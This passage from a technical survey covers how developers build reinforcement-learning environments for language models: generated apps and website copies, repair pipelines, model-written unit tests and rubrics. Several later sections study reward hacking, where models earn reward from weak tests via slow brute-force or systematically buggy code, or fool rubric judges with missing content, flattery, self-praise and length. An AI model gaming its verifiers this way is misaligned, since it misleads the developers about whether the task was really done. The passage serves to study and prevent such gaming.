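Wang and colleagues had enough computing power to use 526 of their 1,000 applications, with 3,315 tasks. They trained three Qwen3 models in these applications and, for comparison, on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the software. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Benchmark | Before training | GPT-5 simulating the software | Generated applications |
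| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCLv3 (tool calling) | 53.8% | 52.5% | 65.9% |
| τ²-bench (customer service conversations) | 26.4% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
| MCP-Universe (real online tools) | 6.7% | 6.2% | 11.2% |

None of the applications was built to resemble these benchmarks, so the gains are good evidence that practice in invented software carries over. But much of the improvement on BFCLv3 was on easy tasks. The score rose by 26.7 points on tasks that needed few tool calls and by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most. The training reward penalised malformed calls, so the model may have learned mainly to call tools correctly.

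A 4-billion-parameter model trained on only ten applications became much worse on the benchmarks, probably because it overfitted to them. With 100 applications it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further.

Cai and colleagues report a much larger gain on one part of τ²-bench. Their 30-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% on telephone-company tasks, compared with 26.3% for an Alibaba model of the same family and size. On airline tasks, the difference was only four points. They regard τ²-bench as close to their training tasks, and they changed the training algorithm too, so the environments account for only part of the gain.

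### Copies of websites

Agents that use a browser need pages to click on as well as a database. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of 149 real websites and had it write a working copy of each, with pages, server code and a database. GPT-5.2 then tested each copy in a browser and fixed what didn't work. Making a copy and its roughly 50 tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

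Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack, but a copy made from screenshots reproduces far less of the original. Four graduate students tried the sites and found that 90% of functions worked. Navigation and forms always worked, and search worked 81% of the time.

Each task came with a short program that found the answer in the site's database. If the task was to name the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, the program searched for it and saved the result for the verifier. In a sample of about 30 tasks, the students could carry out 90%, but the verifiers judged only 76% correctly. The verifiers' errors most often arose because resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the saved answers no longer matched. Running the programs again after each reset fixes this.

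Chae and colleagues trained small models to imitate successful attempts on 97 of the sites. One model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 7.9% to 13.9% on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 browser tasks, which is a gain of ten tasks.

Microsoft used a slower method for *Fara-1.5*, a family of models that operate a browser. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six sites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, for tasks that require a login or can't be undone. They recorded people using the real services and gave the recordings to GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, which wrote the copies. The first version usually had dead buttons and missing features, which typically took three to five rounds of human review to fix. After each attempt at a task, a program listed every database row that had changed, and a judge model checked whether these were exactly the changes the task required.

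*Fara-1.5* provides little evidence of how useful such sites are for reinforcement learning, because the six sites supplied only 12.8% of the training data and the training was answer distillation from OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### How much of the work is repair

Agent World Model's tests catch code that crashes, the easiest kind of fault to find, but miss many others. When Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 finished applications, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, but the models estimated that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible, respectively. Noronha and colleagues checked their 300 Agent World Model tasks by hand and kept only 217.

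Using a stronger coding model doesn't eliminate bugs. Tool code written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5. Yet 89% of Claude's applications contained bugs, compared with 83% of GPT-5's, although Claude's had fewer bugs per application.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), measures how much a more thorough repair process helps. They had a language model generate 500 websites for shopping, banking, healthcare and three other fields, with 6,842 tasks. The first drafts averaged 12.4 defects each, such as links that led nowhere, products with different prices on different pages, and forms with no submit button. A program searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

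In their repair process, simple programs first look for broken links and invalid data. Four copies of GPT-4 with different instructions then examine the site's structure, its content, its consistency from page to page, and whether an agent can complete each task. The system ranks the defects by severity and by how many other faults depend on them. It repairs the affected parts, rechecks the surrounding pages and repeats the process. After three rounds, the average number of defects had fallen to 4.2, and 90.7% of tasks were possible. The complete method reached 94.8%, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

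| Checks used to guide repairs | Tasks that can be completed | Success rate of people trying the tasks | Minutes per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (first draft) | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Simple programs only | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 checker | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five GPT-4 checks | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| Simple programs and four specialised checkers | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

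The search for a working sequence of actions also determines when the system stops making repairs, so the 94.8% figure alone could overstate how well the repairs work. The human success rate is a more independent test, and it rose even more. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably write a better first draft.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small agent on the sites and tested it on unseen ones. It completed 58.7% of tasks after training on fully repaired sites. When they left out the checker that tests whether tasks can be completed, 75.6% of the training tasks were possible and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%. Content errors were the most common defects, but when the researchers put different defects back into repaired sites, missing buttons and unreachable forms harmed learning most.

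Training on repaired sites also raised the agent's scores on existing benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent scored 29.6% after training on the first drafts and 37.2% after training on repaired sites with a reward only for finishing a task. On MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises, the corresponding scores were 38.9% and 48.5%. Rewarding partial progress, which the system could read from the database, raised the scores further, to 43.8% on WebShop and 55.4% on MiniWoB++. On a set of WebArena tasks, repair alone raised the score from 12.4% to 14.7%, an increase within the margin of error.

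These losses may be smaller for large language models. The agent had fewer than 10 million parameters and learned with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned prediction of the reward. Under PPO, failures on an impossible task can push the agent away from sensible actions. With group-relative advantages and a pass/fail reward, an impossible task only wastes computing power. A verifier that is sometimes wrong, like the faulty calendar test, does more harm.

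Repair also changes how hard a set of tasks appears to be. In the harder *AutoGym* set, 57% of the 350 first drafts were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning it scored below 0.3 on average. After three rounds of repair, 280 usable tasks remained, and 39% of them were hard. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143 even though the set had shrunk by a fifth, so dozens of tasks had looked harder than they were because they were broken. A developer that selected first drafts by their failure rate would have kept many of these broken tasks. Human inspectors then checked every remaining task, and Noronha and colleagues do not include that labour in their cost of $2–5 per task.

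## How a frontier model writes unit tests that serve as rewards

For most coding tasks, the verifier is a set of unit tests. Real repositories often include them, but most contest organisers keep theirs private, and a task invented by an author model has no tests until a model writes them.

Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should produce. In the calendar task, the input might be two meetings, 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–11:00, and the expected output 9:00–11:00. The input only has to obey the task's rules, such as that every meeting ends after it starts. To get the output right, the author model has to solve the task for that input. If it works out the answer in words instead of running code, it makes more mistakes as the input grows.

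Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, measured how often models get both the input and the output of a test right. They had eight large models write both directly for contest problems, and counted a test as valid only if known correct programs passed it. Depending on the model, 23% to 42% of the tests were valid.

When a model writes the expected outputs directly, the tests also stay small. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cafeteria problem, in which a program must find the most expensive combination of a main dish and a side dish, excluding forbidden pairs, from up to 100,000 dishes of each kind. AceCoder, an earlier system in which a model writes inputs and outputs together, produced 16 tests with at most five dishes of each kind. A program that tries every pair checks at most 25 combinations in these tests,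 but at full size it would have to check 10 billion and would run far past the time limit.

### From a problem to a set of tests

Usually, the author model writes only the test inputs, and the expected outputs come from running a reference solution. He et al. did this for 26,600 contest problems, using GPT-4o as the author model and solutions that people had submitted to contest sites as the references.

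GPT-4o first writes ten small inputs, then short programs that generate larger ones at random. If the answer is always yes or no, it writes a separate generator for each answer, since random inputs might nearly all have the same one. It also describes several flawed solutions someone might submit, such as trying every combination, and writes generators for inputs that would make those solutions fail or take too long.

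Some of these inputs break the rules of the problem, so GPT-4o also writes a validator program to check them, and the pipeline discards any that fail. It then runs up to eight human solutions on the rest. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline accepts their shared outputs as the expected outputs. About a quarter of the problems have more than one acceptable answer, and for these GPT-4o writes a special function to compare answers.

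Each problem gets an average of 39 tests, which together cost $0.23, or roughly $6,100 for the whole collection. That is far below the usual price of a task, but people had already written the problems and solutions.

In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) divide the work between two agents. One writes the generator and the other writes the validator. If an input breaks a rule, the first agent gets the validator's error message. The validator can still miss a rule, and Wang and colleagues have no automatic check for that. Human experts make such mistakes too. For example, one problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, had an invalid test.

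*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the risk by having the author model write three validators and 40 inputs to test them on. Ten of the inputs are valid and 30 break a rule only slightly. The pipeline keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly.

The finished tests also need to catch errors, so the builder can run them on programs known to be wrong, as DeepSeek-AI did with its contest problems. If there are no such programs, a model can make some by adding errors to a correct one. Zhou and colleagues do this for problems where the solution exchanges messages with a judging program. The author model makes small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and writes three candidate judging programs. The pipeline looks for one that accepts the original solution and rejects as many of the altered copies as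 possible.

A newly invented problem has no human solutions to run. Zhou and colleagues have the author model write both an efficient solution and a slow one that tries every possibility and is much harder to get wrong. They keep the problem only if the two agree on every test that the slow program can finish. This removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. Some of the remaining errors probably come from problems where the model misread its own wording and made the same mistake in both programs.

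### Edge cases

A common bug in the calendar task is to give a merged meeting the end time of whichever meeting started later.

| Meetings | Correct output | Output of the faulty program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–12:00 | 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–12:00 | 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–12:00 |
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–11:00 | 9:00–11:00 | 9:00–11:00 |
| 9:00–12:00 and 10:00–11:00 | 9:00–12:00 | 9:00–11:00 |

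The faulty program passes the tests in the first two rows, even though they look like a reasonable set. Only the third row, where one meeting lies inside the other, exposes the bug. A generator that picks four different times at random and pairs them at random into two meetings would find the bug quickly. One meeting would lie inside the other a third of the time, so the chance that ten such tests all miss the bug is less than 2%.

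Random test inputs often miss errors that occur on only a few inputs. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) mentions the Fermat test, a fast but occasionally wrong method of checking whether a number is prime. One version accepts an odd number n as prime if dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. This holds for every odd prime, but also for 341, which is 11 × 31. The method wrongly accepts only 245 odd numbers below a million, so a thousand random odd numbers from that range would miss all of them about 61% of the time. A single test with 341 would catch the error, but the model writing the tests has to anticipate that a solution might use this method.

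### False accepts and false rejects

Two numbers describe how often a set of tests gives the wrong verdict. The false accept rate, a, is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the false reject rate, b, is the share of correct programs that fail. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, a correct program earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

expected reward gap = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

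With perfect tests, the gap between the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong programs accepted is 1. If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, the gap is 0.85. At 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0, wrong programs receive more reward on average than correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues measured both rates for five sets of tests, using 195,988 programs, half of them correct, that people had submitted to 7,538 contest problems. CodeContests is an older training set whose builders made most of the tests by randomly altering existing inputs. In TACO, a language model wrote the inputs directly. The *AutoCode* tests in this comparison came from OpenAI's o3.

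| Test set | False accept rate a | False reject rate b | Gap 1 − a − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 0.46 |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.60 |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 0.62 |
| HardTests (the set by He and colleagues) | 12.1% | 25.8% | 0.62 |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 0.82 |

False rejects are the larger problem in every row. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of them to invalid inputs, on which a correct program may crash or give a meaningless answer.

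A smaller gap weakens the training signal. If a fraction p of a large group of attempts is correct and a fraction p′ passes, the average advantage of a correct attempt is

(1 − p)(1 − a − b) / √(p′(1 − p′)), where p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

In the calendar example (p = 3/8), it falls from +1.29 with perfect tests to about +1.08 with *AutoCode*'s error rates and about +0.66 with those of CodeContests.

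On hard tasks, even a low false accept rate can mean that most rewarded attempts are wrong. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct. At *AutoCode*'s rates, about 17 of those would pass, along with about 36 of the 980 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. *HardTests* reports a similar problem with programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. On the hardest problems, only 17.8% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct. With HardTests the figure was 55.9%, so nearly half of the passing programs were still wrong.

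### Why systematic errors are worse

The two rates are averages, and tests with the same average can have very different effects. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 10% contain a bug that the tests never catch, and 60% are wrong in ways that the tests always catch. The false accept rate is 10/70, or about 14%. Tests that accept each wrong attempt at random 14% of the time would have about the same rate.

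If the tests make random errors, a correct attempt always earns 1 and every kind of wrong attempt earns 0.14 on average. These errors slow learning but average out over many attempts, so training still favours correct code. If the tests always miss one particular bug, attempts with that bug also earn 1. If training raises the probability of correct and buggy attempts in proportion, the model ends up writing correct code 75% of the time and buggy code 25% of the time. Every attempt then passes, and the model learns nothing more from the task. If the buggy version is easier to write and starts out more common, it stays more common. The false accept rate that the builder measured before training doesn't predict this, because training changes which wrong programs the model writes.

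A faulty reference solution can even reverse the reward signal. If the calendar tests include one meeting nested inside another and the reference solution has the bug described above, the three correct attempts fail and the five faulty ones pass. Both error rates are 100% and the gap is −1, so training teaches the model the bug.

Real test errors tend to be concentrated in particular problems. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million labelled submissions through the old tests for 10,166 CodeContests problems. For more than 4,000 problems, these tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The main causes were invalid inputs, which made up a third of the generated tests, and the lack of special comparison functions for problems with several right answers. *AutoCode*'s errors are much rarer but also concentrated. In a trial on 720 recent problems with 33 programs each, its tests agreed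 with the official verdict on every program for 85.6% of the problems, so all the errors fell on the other 100 or so.

A developer is likely to notice tests that reject everything, because the model being trained never passes and a difficulty filter removes the task. Tests that accept a particular kind of wrong program are harder to notice, because the pass rate rises during training just as it would if the model were improving.

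### How weak tests invite reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier without doing the task. A model can do this unintentionally. If it produces a flawed solution by chance and the solution earns reward, the training program makes similar solutions more likely.

This could easily happen with the cafeteria problem. He and colleagues print a program that tries every pair of dishes and passes all of AceCoder's tests, although it is too slow to count as a solution. In reinforcement learning it would earn full reward, and it is simpler to write than an efficient program, so training would give the model no incentive to find a faster method. Tests that miss slow programs matter more for models than for people, because slowness caused 30.0% of the models' failures and 14.9% of the human failures in the programs that He and colleagues examined.

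To see how the tests affected training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. They evaluated both versions on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Wang and colleagues similarly compared the original CodeContests tests with their improved ones, using Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model they had already fine-tuned on reasoning examples.

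| Trained model and measure | Before training | Weaker tests | Better tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, one attempt per problem | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, at least one success in ten | 56.2% | 57.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, easy problems | – | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medium problems | – | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, hard problems | – | 32.9% | 34.0% |

Practice with TACO's tests made the small model slightly worse on single attempts. The model may have picked up habits that only weak tests accept, but TACO's tests also reject many correct programs, which could have the same effect. The clearest gain from better tests, in the second row, is eight problems out of 105. The other gains are between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points, and each comparison uses a single pair of training runs. Better tests probably produce better models, but the evidence for a large effect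 on coding ability is weak.

### How well models write tests

*Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models could write valid tests and whether they could find a particular bug. It used 208 problems that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved on its first attempt, so the problems were not too hard for the models. In one task, a model wrote an input generator, which counted as valid if at least five correct programs gave identical answers on every input it produced. In the other, the model also received a wrong program and had to write a generator whose inputs would make that program fail.

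Most models wrote a valid generator more than 70% of the time on the first try, and with five or more tries o1 did better than human experts. Finding the bug was harder. Most models succeeded less than 60% of the time on the first try, and the six human experts, all students with at least three years of contest experience, did considerably better with 15 minutes per program. Many of the bugs were simple but depended on a detail in the problem statement. The models' success rates rose significantly when Cao and colleagues gave them a human explanation of the bug, which indicates that much of the difficulty was in understanding what was wrong.

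Programs whose only fault is slowness seem especially hard to expose. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1's tests exposed 42.0% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that exceeded the time limit.

A high average can hide these failures. If a hundred wrong programs share an obvious mistake and one has a subtle mistake, a single easy test catches 99% of them. To correct for this, Luo and colleagues recorded which official tests each wrong program failed, as a row of ones and zeros. If one program fails only test 1, another fails only test 2 and a third fails both, the third row is the sum of the other two and adds no independent pattern. For each problem, they kept as many wrong programs as there were independent patterns (the rank of the matrix) and chose programs whose failures overlapped as little as possible. They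 also dropped programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, because almost any test set would catch those.

The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems. In a trial on 100 problems, tests written with one method caught nearly all of the wrong programs in the full collection but just over half of those selected for TC-Bench.

Luo and colleagues then compared five ways of producing tests. These are the results with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the author model.

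| How the model produces tests | Valid tests | Wrong programs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes inputs and outputs directly | 32.9% | 23.7% |
| Writes inputs and several solutions, which vote on the output | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| Writes input generators and a slow solution | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| Writes random and edge-case generators; a known correct program gives the outputs | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| Uses the method of He and colleagues, also with a correct program | 71.6% | 63.0% |

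The last row is the best result for any combination of model and method, and even those tests missed more than a third of the selected bugs. Having a correct program mattered far more than which model wrote the tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller open model, caught 58.1% of the wrong programs using the method in the fourth row, only four points fewer than Claude. It caught 18.7% when it wrote inputs and outputs directly.

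The slow solution helped little here, although a similar check worked well for Zhou and colleagues, who used it to discard doubtful problems. Luo and colleagues had to keep every problem, including those for which the model's slow solution was wrong.

The choice of model to write the tests matters more on hard problems. He and colleagues had four models write tests for 500 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. On the easiest problems, more than 99% of the programs that passed were correct, whichever model had written the tests. On the hardest, the figure was 76.8% with tests from Qwen3-Coder, 84.2% with GPT-4o, 87.1% with Kimi K2 and 93.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.

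Zhou and colleagues report much better results with GPT-5. On their 720 recent problems, the tests accepted 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones, a gap of 0.975 between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs. Part of the improvement over o3's 0.82 may come from the stronger model, but the problems and programs also differed, and language models had written the programs. The results of removing one part of the method at a time suggest that no single part was decisive. For instance, without the generators for slow programs, the false accept rate rose only from 1.3% to 1.4%.

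These rates depend heavily on the sample. He and colleagues found that HardTests rejected about 7% of correct human programs, averaged over four difficulty levels, whereas Zhou and colleagues found 25.8%. The older test sets also did worse in the second study, so the choice of problems or the way of running the programs probably accounts for much of the difference. In He and colleagues' own figures for human programs, 81.5% of those that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 79.1% of those that passed HardTests.

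Tests can also catch most wrong programs overall but be fully reliable for only a minority of problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* describes SAGA, a method that combines human expertise with a model's reasoning. Its tests caught 90.62% of wrong programs, but they caught every known wrong program for only 32.58% of the problems. For the other two thirds, at least one wrong program passed the tests, and a model in training can exploit consistent loopholes of this kind.

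### Tests that check properties

A test doesn't need a stored output if a program can recognise a correct answer. For a sorting task, the test can check that the output is in order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input. The test writer can then use lists of any length without sorting them first. However, the checks have to cover everything a correct answer requires. A test that checked only the order would accept a program that always returned an empty list, which is an easy way for a model in training to earn reward.

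In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) had models write test harnesses, which are programs that generate inputs and check the outputs. A harness can check the output for certain properties, or compare it with a fixed answer or the output of a slow solution. They gave the model a faulty program and counted the harness as a success if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

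| Model and kind of test | MBPP+Fix | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, fixed outputs | 49.3% | 54.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, harness | 68.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training, fixed outputs | 72.7% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training, harness | 74.1% | 69.9% | 74.4% |

Without special training, harnesses were much better on MBPP+Fix, a set of short programs, and much worse on problems from the contest site Codeforces. There, the share of responses that wrongly failed the correct program rose from 21.6% to 33.9%. Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen3-4B, first on successful harnesses from Qwen3-32B and then by reinforcement learning. A harness earned 1 for exposing the bug while passing the correct program, and 0.1 if its inputs brought out the bug but its check gave the wrong verdict. Harnesses then did better than fixed outputs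 on all three benchmarks, but by less than five points each time. Most of the improvement came from the training, which helped both kinds of test. (Other systems that train models to write tests include CURE and *ATGen*.)

### Predicting a test's quality without running it

Running a candidate test usually means building the whole project first, which can be slow for a large repository. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the results from the text of the code and the test. The model predicts whether the tests would still run successfully with the new one added, whether the new test would execute lines that the existing tests miss, and whether it would catch more mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate errors.

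Whether a test catches mutants matters because a test can execute a line without checking that its result is right. Bruches and colleagues cite a study at Meta in which many of the model-written tests that engineers accepted caught more mutants without executing any new lines.

They trained and tested the model on 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go, and ran the tests to get the right answers. The model's predictions had an average F1 score of 0.69. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect predictor scores 1. That may be good enough to decide which candidate tests to run first, but a developer would still have to run a test before using it as a reward.

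The savings in computing time are also uncertain. Execution is already fast for contest problems, where He and colleagues needed an average of 5.1 seconds on an ordinary processor to check a program. Large repositories would benefit more, but Bruches and colleagues left out projects that needed extra installation steps and tests that took more than 30 seconds, so their results offer little evidence about the slowest cases. A test can also pass all three checks and still be wrong. If the existing code has a bug and the author model treats the code's output as correct, the test runs successfully and may well catch mutants, but it would reject an attempt that fixed the bug.

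## How a frontier model writes rubrics for answers that no program can check

Unit tests can mark code, but no program can tell whether medical advice is sound or an explanation of a chemical reaction is complete. For tasks like these, the author model writes a rubric and a judge model applies it. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (sum of weight × criterion score) / (sum of weights)

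A criterion scores 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. With a single criterion, such as "gives the correct number", the formula reduces to an ordinary pass/fail reward.

Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full requirement is 780 milliequivalents (his base deficit of 40 × his weight × 0.3), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because rapid correction is risky. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria. The table applies four of them to three invented answers, using the weights from the training runs: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one.

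| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Notes that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

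Answer A recommends all 780 units at once, yet it scores not far below B, which states the right dose but omits the calculation. If the judge also mistakenly credits A with explaining the partial correction, A's score rises to 0.67, above B's.

Gunjal and colleagues use a fourth category, pitfalls, for mistakes to avoid. An answer earns a weight of 0.9 for avoiding one, so even an empty answer can score above zero. If the rubric above had a pitfall for recommending the full dose at once, an empty answer would score 0.9/3.9, or 0.23. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a toolkit that instead subtracts the weight when an answer makes the mistake, and divides by the positive weights alone. An empty answer then scores 0, and answer A drops to (1.3 − 0.9)/3.0, or 0.13.

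### Writing the rubric and applying it

Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question, each a single sentence that a non-expert could check. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote rubrics for 20,625 science questions. Both sets averaged 7.5 criteria per question. At one model call per question, the two sets took about 41,000 calls.

Every rollout has to be judged, so the cost of judging recurs throughout training. In a small training run by Rao and Callison-Burch, it came to about $12 for 12,800 rollouts, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. They used 402 prompts with detailed instructions, for which human experts had already written the criteria. Qwen3-4B trained on 80% of the prompts, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged its answers. The run had 50 steps, each with eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts.

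The run is weaker evidence of how much rubrics help. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, but Rao and Callison-Burch chose that step as the best of ten using the same 81 prompts. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

The judge can be much weaker than the model that writes the rubric, because a good rubric already specifies what to check. Gunjal and colleagues trained models using several judges, with and without rubrics written by GPT-4o. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, the trained model scored 22.0% without a rubric and 26.7% with one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores were 25.3% and 27.9%. Qwen-7B-Instruct with a rubric thus produced a better model than GPT-4o-mini without one. A developer could therefore take only the rubrics from a frontier model and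 use a small model of its own as the judge.

### How well model-written rubrics work

In the HealthBench experiment that showed the value of giving the rubric writer reference answers, Gunjal and colleagues also tested doctors' rubrics and two kinds of rating without a rubric. They used 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
| --- | --- |
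| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates each answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that the author model wrote without a reference answer worked about as well as showing the judge a reference answer. When the model had a reference answer, its rubrics matched those written by doctors; their 1.1-point lead is too small to mean much.

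In the larger medical and science runs, rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, over a judge that simply rated answers. In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. This would let it mark answer A down heavily for its dangerous dose. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

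GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so a model could score well by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly, without giving better answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because multiple-choice questions have known answers.

The choice of model to write the rubrics made only a modest difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models gave scores from 31.1% to 34.2%, with GPT-4o's the highest. Those from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is about the size of the model in training, gave 31.9%. Giving o3-mini reference answers raised the score from its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger gain than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six.

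The weights and pitfalls didn't help either. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating the mistakes that matter is hard for a model. The pitfalls' wording may also have contributed to their failure to help. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls as things to achieve, but the one printed in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that read this literally as a merit would reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

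### How the answer gets into the rubric

The dose in the bicarbonate example came straight from the reference answer. An attempt that happens to recommend 150 units earns a third of the points available in the table for doing so. Any other dose, such as 300 units, earns nothing on that criterion, even if a doctor might defend it. Training can therefore teach the model to recommend the reference dose even if it is wrong.

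The author model also adds knowledge of its own. In one of the science examples, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. From this, o3-mini wrote seven criteria. One requires the answer to contrast ethanol, which is polar, with benzene, which is not, and another penalises treating boric acid as an ionic compound. Neither point was in the reference answer, so the rubric amounts to an outline of how o3-mini would have explained the difference in solubility.

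There is therefore no sharp line between a marking scheme and an answer. Seven specific criteria may contain most of a good chemistry answer, although a criterion that only requires concise writing conveys almost nothing about chemistry. Specific criteria are probably also more useful for training, since the fixed general list gave poor results. A developer that wants the benefit of model-written rubrics probably can't avoid taking some of the author model's knowledge too.

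### Credit for content that is missing

A rubric produces reliable scores only if the judge applying it is reliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models' verdicts with those of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, agreed on about 92% of each. In most of its errors, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the panel did not.

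They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each judge and looked at the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

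The most common error, a third of the total, was to accept half of a two-part requirement. If a criterion asks for a dose and the reason for it, an answer with only the dose may get full credit. In other cases the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted any remark on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, with a similar mix of types. Errors of this kind don't average out because they are systematic.

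Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the problem more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend checkups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

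Some exploits target the judge's overall impression of an answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and sheer length as typical examples. Mahmoud and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models added long, favourable reviews of their own answers.

### What a rubric leaves out

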